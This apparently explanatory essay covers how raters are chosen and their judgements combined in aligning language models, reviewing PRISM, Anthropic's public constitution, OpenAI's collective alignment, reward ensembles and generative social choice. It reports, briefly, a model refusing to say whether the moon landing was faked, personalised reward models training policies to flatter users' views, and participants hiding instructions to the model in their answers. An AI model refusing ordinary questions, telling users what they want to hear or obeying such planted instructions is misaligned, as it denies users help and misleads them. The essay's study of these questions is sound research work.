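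| | Under 45 | 45 or older | Support for the casual answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling workforce | 70% | 30% | 58% | Casual |
| Users | 45% | 55% | 48% | Formal |

Switching to the Borda count, the Copeland rule or the maximal lottery would not help, because they all follow the majority when there are only two answers. If both answers start out equally likely, the policy at β = 10 gives the casual answer 96% of the time with the workforce's votes and 31% of the time with the users' votes.

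The developer could correct the result by weighting each rater by their age group's share of the users divided by its share of the workforce. A younger rater would get a weight of 45/70, or 0.64, and an older one 55/30, or 1.83, so each older rater would count almost three times as much as a younger one. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, suggest corrections of this kind, along with recruiting quotas for each group. Quotas are better where possible, because unequal weights reduce precision. Here, 1,000 weighted raters give only about as much precision as 770 recruited in the right proportions. Weighting also assumes that older people who label data have the same tastes as other older people.

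The developer must also decide whom the model should represent. Weighting the judgements to represent all adults in one country, or everyone the model affects, could change the winner. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) treats this decision as separate from what a model should do when people disagree.

### Six possible groups of raters

Two prompts help to compare the main candidates: "Is it safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin?" and "Should assisted dying be legal?" The correct answer to the first is generally no, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding.

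Developers have mostly used hired annotators, recruited through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend this practice well in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, although they criticise preference-based training in general. They point out that annotators usually judge whether a response meets criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than report what they would want as users. On that view, annotators don't need to resemble the public any more than exam markers do. This defence works for the warfarin question if annotators check a reliable source. On assisted dying, however, much depends on who wrote the criteria. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that this is often a client or project manager. Developers of major models virtually stopped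 reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022, according to an analysis cited by Shanshan Xu and colleagues, so outsiders can rarely check them.

Experts are the obvious choice for the warfarin question. Suppose that people make errors independently. If members of the public are each right 45% of the time, a majority of 1,000 of them is right less than 0.1% of the time. A majority of three pharmacists who are each right 95% of the time is right 99.3% of the time. On assisted dying, experts can correct mistakes about palliative care or the law in other countries, but this gives them no special authority over whether assisted dying should be legal.

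A representative sample has the opposite strengths. Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking everyone the system will affect, or a representative subset if that is impossible. The developer could select this subset the way governments select citizens' assemblies, or the people affected could elect it. On assisted dying, a sample gives everyone the same chance of a say, but the result would depend on which country it was drawn from. A majority can also be prejudiced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm.

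In such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters whom the harm affects most directly, or even giving some people a veto. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably object. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk based on John Broome's theory of fairness, defends the related view that people's claims should count in proportion to their strength. With assisted dying, terminally ill people have a strong claim, but so do disabled people who fear pressure to die. Deciding which claim is stronger comes close to answering the moral question. On the warfarin question, patients have the most at stake, but this doesn't make their answers more accurate.

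Another option is to give groups equal weight whatever their size. This stops a large group from outvoting a religious minority on assisted dying, but somebody has to define the groups, and each member of a large group gets less influence. It makes little sense for the warfarin question, where a small group with a false belief would count as much as everyone else.

Finally, each user could decide. The main argument for this, given in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), is that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone. Personal choice works well for tone and length. But a user who hopes ibuprofen is safe still needs to be told when it isn't, and a model that agreed with every user about assisted dying would tell people on both sides that they were right.

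No group is best for both prompts, so a developer should probably use different raters for different kinds of question. For instance, pharmacists could check the facts in the warfarin answer, and a sample of patients could judge whether it was clear and considerate.

### Three projects that asked the public

Three large projects have collected judgements from people beyond the usual annotators. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, in conversations that were often about the raters' values or a controversial subject. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on rules that members of the public had proposed and voted on. In 2025, OpenAI compared people's rankings of responses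 with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

| | PRISM | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 1,002 | About 1,000 |
| Selection | English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries, with census-matched samples for the UK and US | US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region | English readers living in 19 countries, about a third in the US |
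| Method of combining views | Head-to-head wins and average ratings | Agreement rates of two opinion groups, multiplied together | Proposed rule changes, followed by internal review |
| What changed | No model; the study compared existing ones | An experimental model | The Model Spec |

PRISM shows how much a model's rank can depend on which raters are counted. Llama 7B fell seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven when they counted only those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, since small random samples also changed the ranking. With random samples of 100 participants, the results could barely separate the top ten models.

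Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the US sample, found the model that each group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model. Groups of 100 men chose worse models for the population than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white people appeared to choose models that were better for the population on average, but worse for non-white people.

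No choice of raters could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models they were shown (usually four).

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic's experiment used constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges responses by a list of written principles. The organisers recruited participants through a survey company and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on proposed rules on Polis, an online discussion platform, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The organisers kept 275 of the 1,127 statements participants contributed, removing duplicates, offensive statements and rules this kind of training could not implement, such as a rule to report illegal activity.

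Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The organisers then scored each rule by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, a measure known as group-aware consensus. Suppose one group has 90% of the participants. A rule with 95% support in that group and 20% in the smaller one has 87.5% support overall but scores 0.19, while a rule with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56. Group-aware consensus is Nash welfare with each group counted as one person and its level of support used as its utility.

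The score multiplies the groups' levels of support, so it depends on how the software divides people. Suppose one rule has 75% support in group A and 95% in group B, and another has 88% in A and 80% in B. The first rule leads by 0.71 to 0.70. If the software split A into two groups with identical views, the second would lead by 0.62 to 0.53. Duplicating a group can therefore change the winner, much as duplicating a response can in reward training.

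The organisers kept the highest-scoring rules until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest-scoring rule they kept scored about 0.72, so a rule with unanimous support in one group still needed about 72% support in the other. The organisers also merged similar rules so that no idea would get extra weight just because several people had suggested it. Anthropic's own constitution does not follow this principle, and uses the word "harmless" six times.

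They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half of their concepts, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two performed about equally well in maths and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

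Huang, Siddarth and colleagues found that human raters scored the model trained on Anthropic's constitution 22 Elo points higher for harmlessness than the model trained on the public constitution, which corresponds to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. This difference is small and was only just statistically significant, and they describe the models as equally harmless. The experiment did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, but it does show that a developer can train a usable model on rules chosen by the public, with little apparent downside.

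### OpenAI's public consultation

OpenAI's participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and explained their rankings. The reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. It agreed with the participants about 80% of the time on average. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

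OpenAI used two methods to turn these gaps into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model wrote proposals and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher wrote proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

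OpenAI gave the public much less control than Anthropic did in its experiment. It selected the prompts, decided which proposals to accept, and did not ask participants to approve the final wording. Some of its reasons for caution are good. For example, a participant judging a single political response has little reason to consider what would happen if millions of people used the model for targeted persuasion. But the company can also use this argument to overrule the public on the issues where they disagree most.

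OpenAI calls this work collective alignment, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* has since listed it among the public feedback methods the company is investing in.

### What model judges cannot replace

Model judges are much cheaper than human raters, but the panel of 32 judges described earlier reproduced the spread of human opinion only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. Model judges can also hide disagreement, because they often have to name one winner even when people are divided. Shanshan Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and simple error explained less than a quarter of these cases.

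A developer could instead ask a model to imitate people from different groups. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of how this can appear to work when it doesn't. Two groups are the same size, and option A is preferred by 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The model reverses the groups, predicting 20% for the first and 80% for the second, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct. If the developer gave the first group 70% of the weight and the second 30%, the model would predict 38% support for A when the true figure was 62%. Any check of simulated raters against real people should therefore cover each group separately.

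People can also raise issues that the developer did not think of. In OpenAI's project, the automated method missed something that a researcher inferred from reading the responses, which was that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI acknowledges that a largely automated process may not seem legitimate. Even a perfect prediction of how people would vote does not give them a chance to object or change their minds.

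### From a sample to a population

About 1,070 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate support for one proposal to within 3 percentage points, 95% of the time. Training a model requires much more data, because the model must also respond to prompts that no rater has seen.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, analyses this problem for yes-or-no issues. Each judgement in the sample comes from a randomly chosen person on a randomly chosen issue. A policy's score is the chance that it gives the answer a random person prefers on a random issue. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every available policy's score on the sample is within ε of its score in the population if the number of judgements is at least

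(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where c is a constant and V measures how flexible the available policies are. More precisely, V is the largest number of issues for which every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers matches some available policy. A more flexible model needs more judgements because it can fit the quirks of the people in the sample.

Under this condition, the policy that agrees with the sample most often scores within 2ε of the best available policy, because the sample can overstate the chosen policy's score by at most ε and understate the best one's by at most ε. Halving the error takes at least four times as many judgements. For a large language model, V is probably too high for the formula to give a practical sample size, but it still shows what the size depends on.

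The theorem also assumes independent judgements, which is unrealistic when a few annotators provide most of them. Suppose 40 annotators provide 1,000 judgements each, and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. By the effective-votes formula, each annotator's judgements are equivalent to 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20, independent ones. All 40,000 judgements are therefore equivalent to about 785 independent ones. A developer who wants to represent a population should recruit more people before asking the same people for more judgements.

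If the developer recruits from the wrong population, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that population's views. Somebody also has to decide how often each issue appears, which determines its weight. Qiu proves versions of Arrow's theorem for sampled judgements when there are three or more possible answers, so the conflicts between voting principles remain even in a large sample.

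### Principles instead of preferences

So far, the question has been whose preferences to combine. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that preferences are the wrong target.

A traditional argument for combining them is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely to happen. If the system always prefers an option that everyone prefers, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

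U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because an impartial person would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences are not basic enough to play this role. People form preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change with context and experience. They can also adapt to bad circumstances, so someone who is used to having little may not ask for more. Ratings may also measure the wrong preference, since a rater who would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories might still think, all things considered, that it shouldn't write them.

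One proposal is that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, would help someone think through a difficult choice without pretending to know which option is best, and might refuse a request to harm someone else.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel similarly argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling criticise two common alignment targets: following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't take seriously the need to justify how AI systems operate. They propose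 aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process.

People also disagree about principles, so somebody must still decide who takes part in the process and how to combine their views. Gabriel and Keeling largely accept this, since their account depends on the process being fair. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also relies on principles that result from fair social deliberation. The remaining problems are familiar. In Anthropic's experiment, the organisers had to choose a population, exclude some participants, define opinion groups, and set a cut-off.

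Principles still have an advantage, because people may agree on them more than on individual responses. In Anthropic's experiment, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed with the median statement was 75 percentage points. But some of this agreement may come from vagueness. Almost everyone can support both honesty and kindness, but the participants never decided what to do when the two conflict, so the organisers left that to the model.

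PRISM offers some evidence of this problem. Participants rated in advance how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them, but these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular responses. Kirk and colleagues caution that the task's design may partly explain this. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, go further and argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to justify a model's answers when reasonable people disagree about morality.

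The case for principles is strongest when they are used to limit which preferences count, for example by excluding those that rest on prejudice. The case for using them to avoid voting is weaker, because a principle that everyone accepts may not settle the cases people disagree about. A developer could ask the same people to vote on principles and then on difficult examples, and show them where their answers conflict before taking a final vote.

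## One collective answer or several

A developer needs a final vote only where the model has to treat everyone the same way. Refusals are the clearest case. Suppose 10% of raters think a model should explain how to make a dangerous pathogen more infectious. If the model answered 10% of such requests to reflect their view, anyone who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting the instructions, so this would not be a fair compromise.

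Courts face a similar constraint, since a case can have only one binding ruling. Shanshan Xu and colleagues point out that judges who disagree with the ruling still record their dissents. They suggest that an AI system could likewise give one decision and set out the views that conflict with it.

Tone is at the other extreme. One user can get short answers while another gets long ones, so a vote between them would leave one worse off for no reason. Contested opinions are in between. A city has to decide whether to create more car-free streets, but a chatbot that residents ask about the plan doesn't have to choose a side.

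### Three ways to reflect disagreement

Wu and Bodhwani use a made-up example about car-free streets to distinguish three aims. In it, 50% of people want to expand these streets broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep things as they are.

Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people hold. If the developer finds real support for broad expansion, for exemptions and for no change, the model describes all three positions in one answer. Under steerable pluralism, the model follows a perspective that the user states, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. Distributional pluralism means matching how common each view is, so over many conversations the model argues for broad expansion half the time, for exemptions 30% of the time and for no change 20% of the time.

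A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Someone who reads an answer describing all three positions doesn't learn that one has more than twice as much support as another. A model that matches the population's shares gives each user only one view, and a resident who asks once may never learn that the others exist. That seems a poor way to give advice, but it suits requests for stories or pictures, where the aim is to avoid giving everyone the same thing. Matching the shares also differs from randomising to resolve a majority cycle, because it splits the output even when one response beats all the others. Varied answers are weak evidence that a model matches the population, since it can produce many different views that nobody holds. If nearly everyone agrees, giving nearly the same answer every time is correct.

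### Reward models for groups and individuals

A developer can also train different models for different people. To do this for groups, the developer first divides the raters by traits such as age and country, or clusters people who vote alike. The developer then trains a reward model on each group's comparisons and uses it to train a policy for that group. MaxMin-RLHF begins the same way but combines the groups' reward models into one objective, so everyone gets the same policy.

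In the earlier example of casual and formal answers, giving everyone the formal answer satisfies 52% of users. Giving casual answers to users under 45 and formal answers to older users satisfies 70%, because 70% of each group prefer the style assigned to it. The other 30% get the wrong style because of their age, including some younger users whom the single formal policy would have satisfied. A simple setting that lets each user choose a style would avoid this stereotyping.

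Using narrower groups doesn't remove the problem. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very small groups may not provide enough data to train a reward model.

A personal reward model predicts what one user would prefer. Few users make enough comparisons to train a whole model, so developers often train a shared one and fit only a small part of it to each user, such as a list of numbers that summarises their tastes.

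Personal models may also reinforce what people already believe. If a user gives higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and training then makes the policy agree more often. Halpern and colleagues cite this risk of echo chambers as one reason to train a few reward models instead of one per user. The risk comes from adapting to users' opinions rather than to their taste in tone or length.

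### Ensembles that match the raters' split

Halpern and colleagues propose a method that needs neither groups nor the raters' identities. They train an ensemble, which is a set of reward models with weights that add up to 1. Each reward model votes for whichever of two responses it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the reward models that prefer a response equals the share of raters who prefer it. In practice, the developer tries to minimise

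average of (ensemble's share − raters' share)²

over prompts and pairs of responses drawn from the starting model.

In the colour example, two reward models are enough for perfect calibration. One, with a weight of 0.4, ranks red over green over blue, and the other, with a weight of 0.6, ranks blue over red over green. Together they reproduce the five people's split on every pair. A single reward model that casts all-or-nothing votes has an average squared error of at least 0.107.

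The developer then trains one policy on each reward model. The system can show the user an answer from every policy, merge those answers into one statement, pick the policy that best fits a preference the user has stated, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. In the colour example, drawing at random would give the same result as random dictatorship.

### Why a few reward models can be enough

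A small ensemble can work for the same reason an opinion poll can. Suppose we draw k raters at random and give each one a reward model that reproduces their preferences exactly. If a share p of the population prefers the first response in a pair, the share among the k raters has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). This bound holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over pairs. At least one possible draw must do as well as the average draw, so some ensemble of size k has an average squared error of at most 1/(4k).

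The bound doesn't depend on the size of the population. With eight reward models, it is 0.031, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 18 percentage points between the ensemble's split and the raters' split. With 25 models, the gap is 10 points.

The proof shows that a good small ensemble exists but doesn't show how to find it, because a developer never sees anyone's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt when the exact split on every pair is known.

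They also consider the risk that some reward models in a calibrated ensemble represent extreme views. They measure how often each one disagrees with a randomly chosen rater, and prove that a developer can remove those that disagree most without losing much calibration. For example, suppose the best possible single reward model disagrees with a random rater 5% of the time, and the ensemble's error is 0.0001. By removing at most 10% of the total weight, the developer can exclude every reward model that disagrees more than 67% of the time, and the error stays below about 0.012. However, the guarantee weakens quickly as raters disagree more. If the best single reward model disagreed 20% of the time, the threshold would be above 100%, which excludes nothing. The guarantee is therefore least useful on the contested questions for which someone would want an ensemble.

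### Training an ensemble on real data

The practical method builds the ensemble one reward model at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the share of raters who preferred each response, instead of on the majority's choice.
2. For every pair, calculate the gap between the raters' split and the ensemble's current split.
3. Train another reward model to predict those gaps, and add it to the ensemble.
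4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the error, then repeat from step 2.

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight reward models, each based on Llama 3 8B, on four public datasets with several judgements per pair.

| Dataset | Who judged | Pairs | Judgements per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
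| Reddit TL;DR | People | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |

On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four reward models already had a lower error than any single reward model with all-or-nothing votes could achieve. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

This is a fairly easy standard to beat. A Bradley-Terry model can predict a 60–40 split instead of assigning every vote to one side. In the colour example, its predictions have an average squared error of 0.032, compared with 0.107 for all-or-nothing votes. The comparison is more reasonable if strong policy training follows, because a policy trained on one reward model then gives the higher-scoring response almost every time. A single model trained to predict the raters' shares would have been a harder standard to beat.

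The reward models in each ensemble ranked responses differently, but the printed examples suggest that they differ more in style than in opinion. On the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the top choices of the first five reward models were all cautious and differed mainly in length and emphasis. This may reflect the responses available, because the same starting model wrote all 100 candidates.

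Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee that the ensemble contains anyone's actual views. Suppose half the raters have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, so every pair splits 50–50. An ensemble with one reward model that ranks responses alphabetically and another that ranks them in reverse would then be perfectly calibrated, although neither reflects what anyone cares about. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many populations can produce the same splits, and aim only to find an ensemble that matches the splits. Labels that link several comparisons to the same person would help to rule out such solutions, but the method's main convenience is that it doesn't need them.

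### Writing new statements to represent a population

The methods so far choose among responses or policies. A language model can also write a statement that nobody proposed but that many people would accept. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability to summarise a population's opinions in a short list of statements, called a slate.

Their procedure uses a language model for two tasks. One is to predict how highly a person would rate a statement, based on what that person has written. The other is to write a statement that a group of a given size would rate highly. A voting rule then decides which statements to include. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people, so the rule works like this:

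1. Find the statement for which the 20th-highest predicted rating is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate, and remove the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. Repeat with the people who remain.

The rule adapts a method for electing committees. It removes people once they have a statement, which prevents a majority from filling the whole slate with versions of its own view.

If the model does both tasks perfectly, no group of 20 or more people can justly complain of being ignored. A group's complaint would be justified if its members all rated their assigned statements below a certain level, say 5, but would all rate some other statement at 5 or more. This is impossible because every member is still available at the start of the first round that removes any of them, so the rule could choose the statement they all prefer. The statement it does choose must do at least as well, so everyone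 removed in that round, including at least one member of the group, rates their assigned statement at 5 or more.

Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on abortion policy in August 2024. A sample of 100 US residents, balanced by gender and 2020 vote, answered open-ended questions and rated five example statements. GPT-4o performed both of the procedure's tasks. Its predictions of people's ratings of the example statements were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Of the five statements in the final slate, three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

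A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate and five statements that GPT-4o had written directly from all the first sample's answers. Fish and colleagues matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| | Voting procedure | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| Captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Captured it less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating, out of 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
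| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

Both slates did well, and a difference of six people out of 100 could be due to chance. So most of the success seems to come from the model's ability to summarise opinions, with a small gain from the voting rule. The rule's stronger advantage is its guarantee of proportionality. The last row offers some support for that guarantee, since a complaint needs 20 people to count as a violation, but the test looked for complaints only among the ten statements that participants rated.

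The guarantee also depends on the model's predictions. Fish and colleagues warn about bias and about participants who hide instructions to the model in their answers. For important decisions, they suggest checking the slate by having participants vote on it and on each other's statements, and adopting it only if no large group has a justified complaint.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantee to models that make limited errors, and replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people hold one view and a tenth holds the opposite one, its rule requires statements of the first view to fill 90% of the space, because a slate with one equally long statement for each side would be misleading. On four datasets of drug reviews and opinions about city improvements, the new procedure produced more satisfying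 and proportional slates than four simpler methods.

### The Habermas machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed to produce one statement that a whole group would endorse. It is called the Habermas machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communication inspired it. Members of a small group first write down their opinions on a social or political issue. The system drafts group statements, the members criticise them, and the system revises them.

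The system uses a voting rule to choose between the drafts. It models how each member would judge the candidate statements and, according to Fish and colleagues, combines the resulting rankings with a rule by Markus Schulze. Schulze's rule selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it compares chains of head-to-head wins, and each chain is as strong as its narrowest win. In the earlier example with 12 raters, A beats B with 7 votes, B beats C with 8, and C beats A with 9. B's chain to A through C has a strength of 8, which is more than the 7 votes in A's direct win over B. B also beats C directly with 8 votes, while C's chain to B through A has a strength of 7, so B wins.

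The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them more informative, clearer and less biased. Participants often changed their views during the process. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided after the AI mediation, but not after members simply shared their opinions with each other.

That comparison is good evidence that the mediation had an effect beyond exposing people to other views. It doesn't show that the shared position was better, and people can endorse the same statement because it leaves out what they disagree about. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation. This matters if people value being heard by each other as well as agreeing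 on a text.

The Habermas machine suits a committee that has to issue a joint recommendation, because the committee needs a single statement. A government that wants to know what the public thinks about abortion would learn more from the slate of statements that generative social choice produces, because a single statement acceptable to everyone would hide the main disagreement.

### Do these methods match real groups' views?

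Recent evidence on this is thin and mostly indirect. Wu and Bodhwani's 2026 survey covered 70 works, of which only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real human population to measure it against. Four of the 29 tested whether a model covered the range of views in a population as a whole, and none tested this for a particular country or subgroup.

There is better evidence that ordinary methods fail. According to Shanshan Xu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that training on merged labels rewards a model for taking a clear side just as much when raters are divided as when they agree. Halpern and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, as evidence that models told to adopt a particular viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers. This is a problem for the easiest form of steerable pluralism, describing a group in the prompt.

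The positive results concern whole populations. The reward ensembles came closer to the overall split among raters, and the abortion slate satisfied most of a new sample. Neither result shows that the method accurately represents particular groups, such as older women or religious minorities. Testing this would require many more people, because a group that makes up 4% of a sample of 1,000 has only 40 members. The margin of error on their support for a view would be about 15 percentage points, so a 10-point error in a model's estimate of that support could easily go undetected.

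### Limits that apply to all users

A system that offers several answers still needs limits on what any of them may contain. Some of these methods automatically exclude views that are rare, whether or not they are harmful. An ensemble of eight reward models is unlikely to include one for a view that 1% of raters hold, even if that view is a harmless preference for old-fashioned spelling. But if 20% of raters enjoy insults aimed at a minority, a well-calibrated ensemble should reflect that preference.

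Halpern and colleagues accept that calibration is sometimes the wrong goal and that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly sensitive issues. They warn that refusing too often makes a model less useful, and that an answer that seems neutral can still be biased.

It is therefore sensible to set common limits first and allow variety within them. A developer could use one vote, or a set of agreed principles, to decide what the model must refuse and which facts it must not change to please a user. Users could then choose the tone, and on contested questions the model could describe the main views and how common they are. People will also disagree about where the limits belong, but that question needs a single answer.
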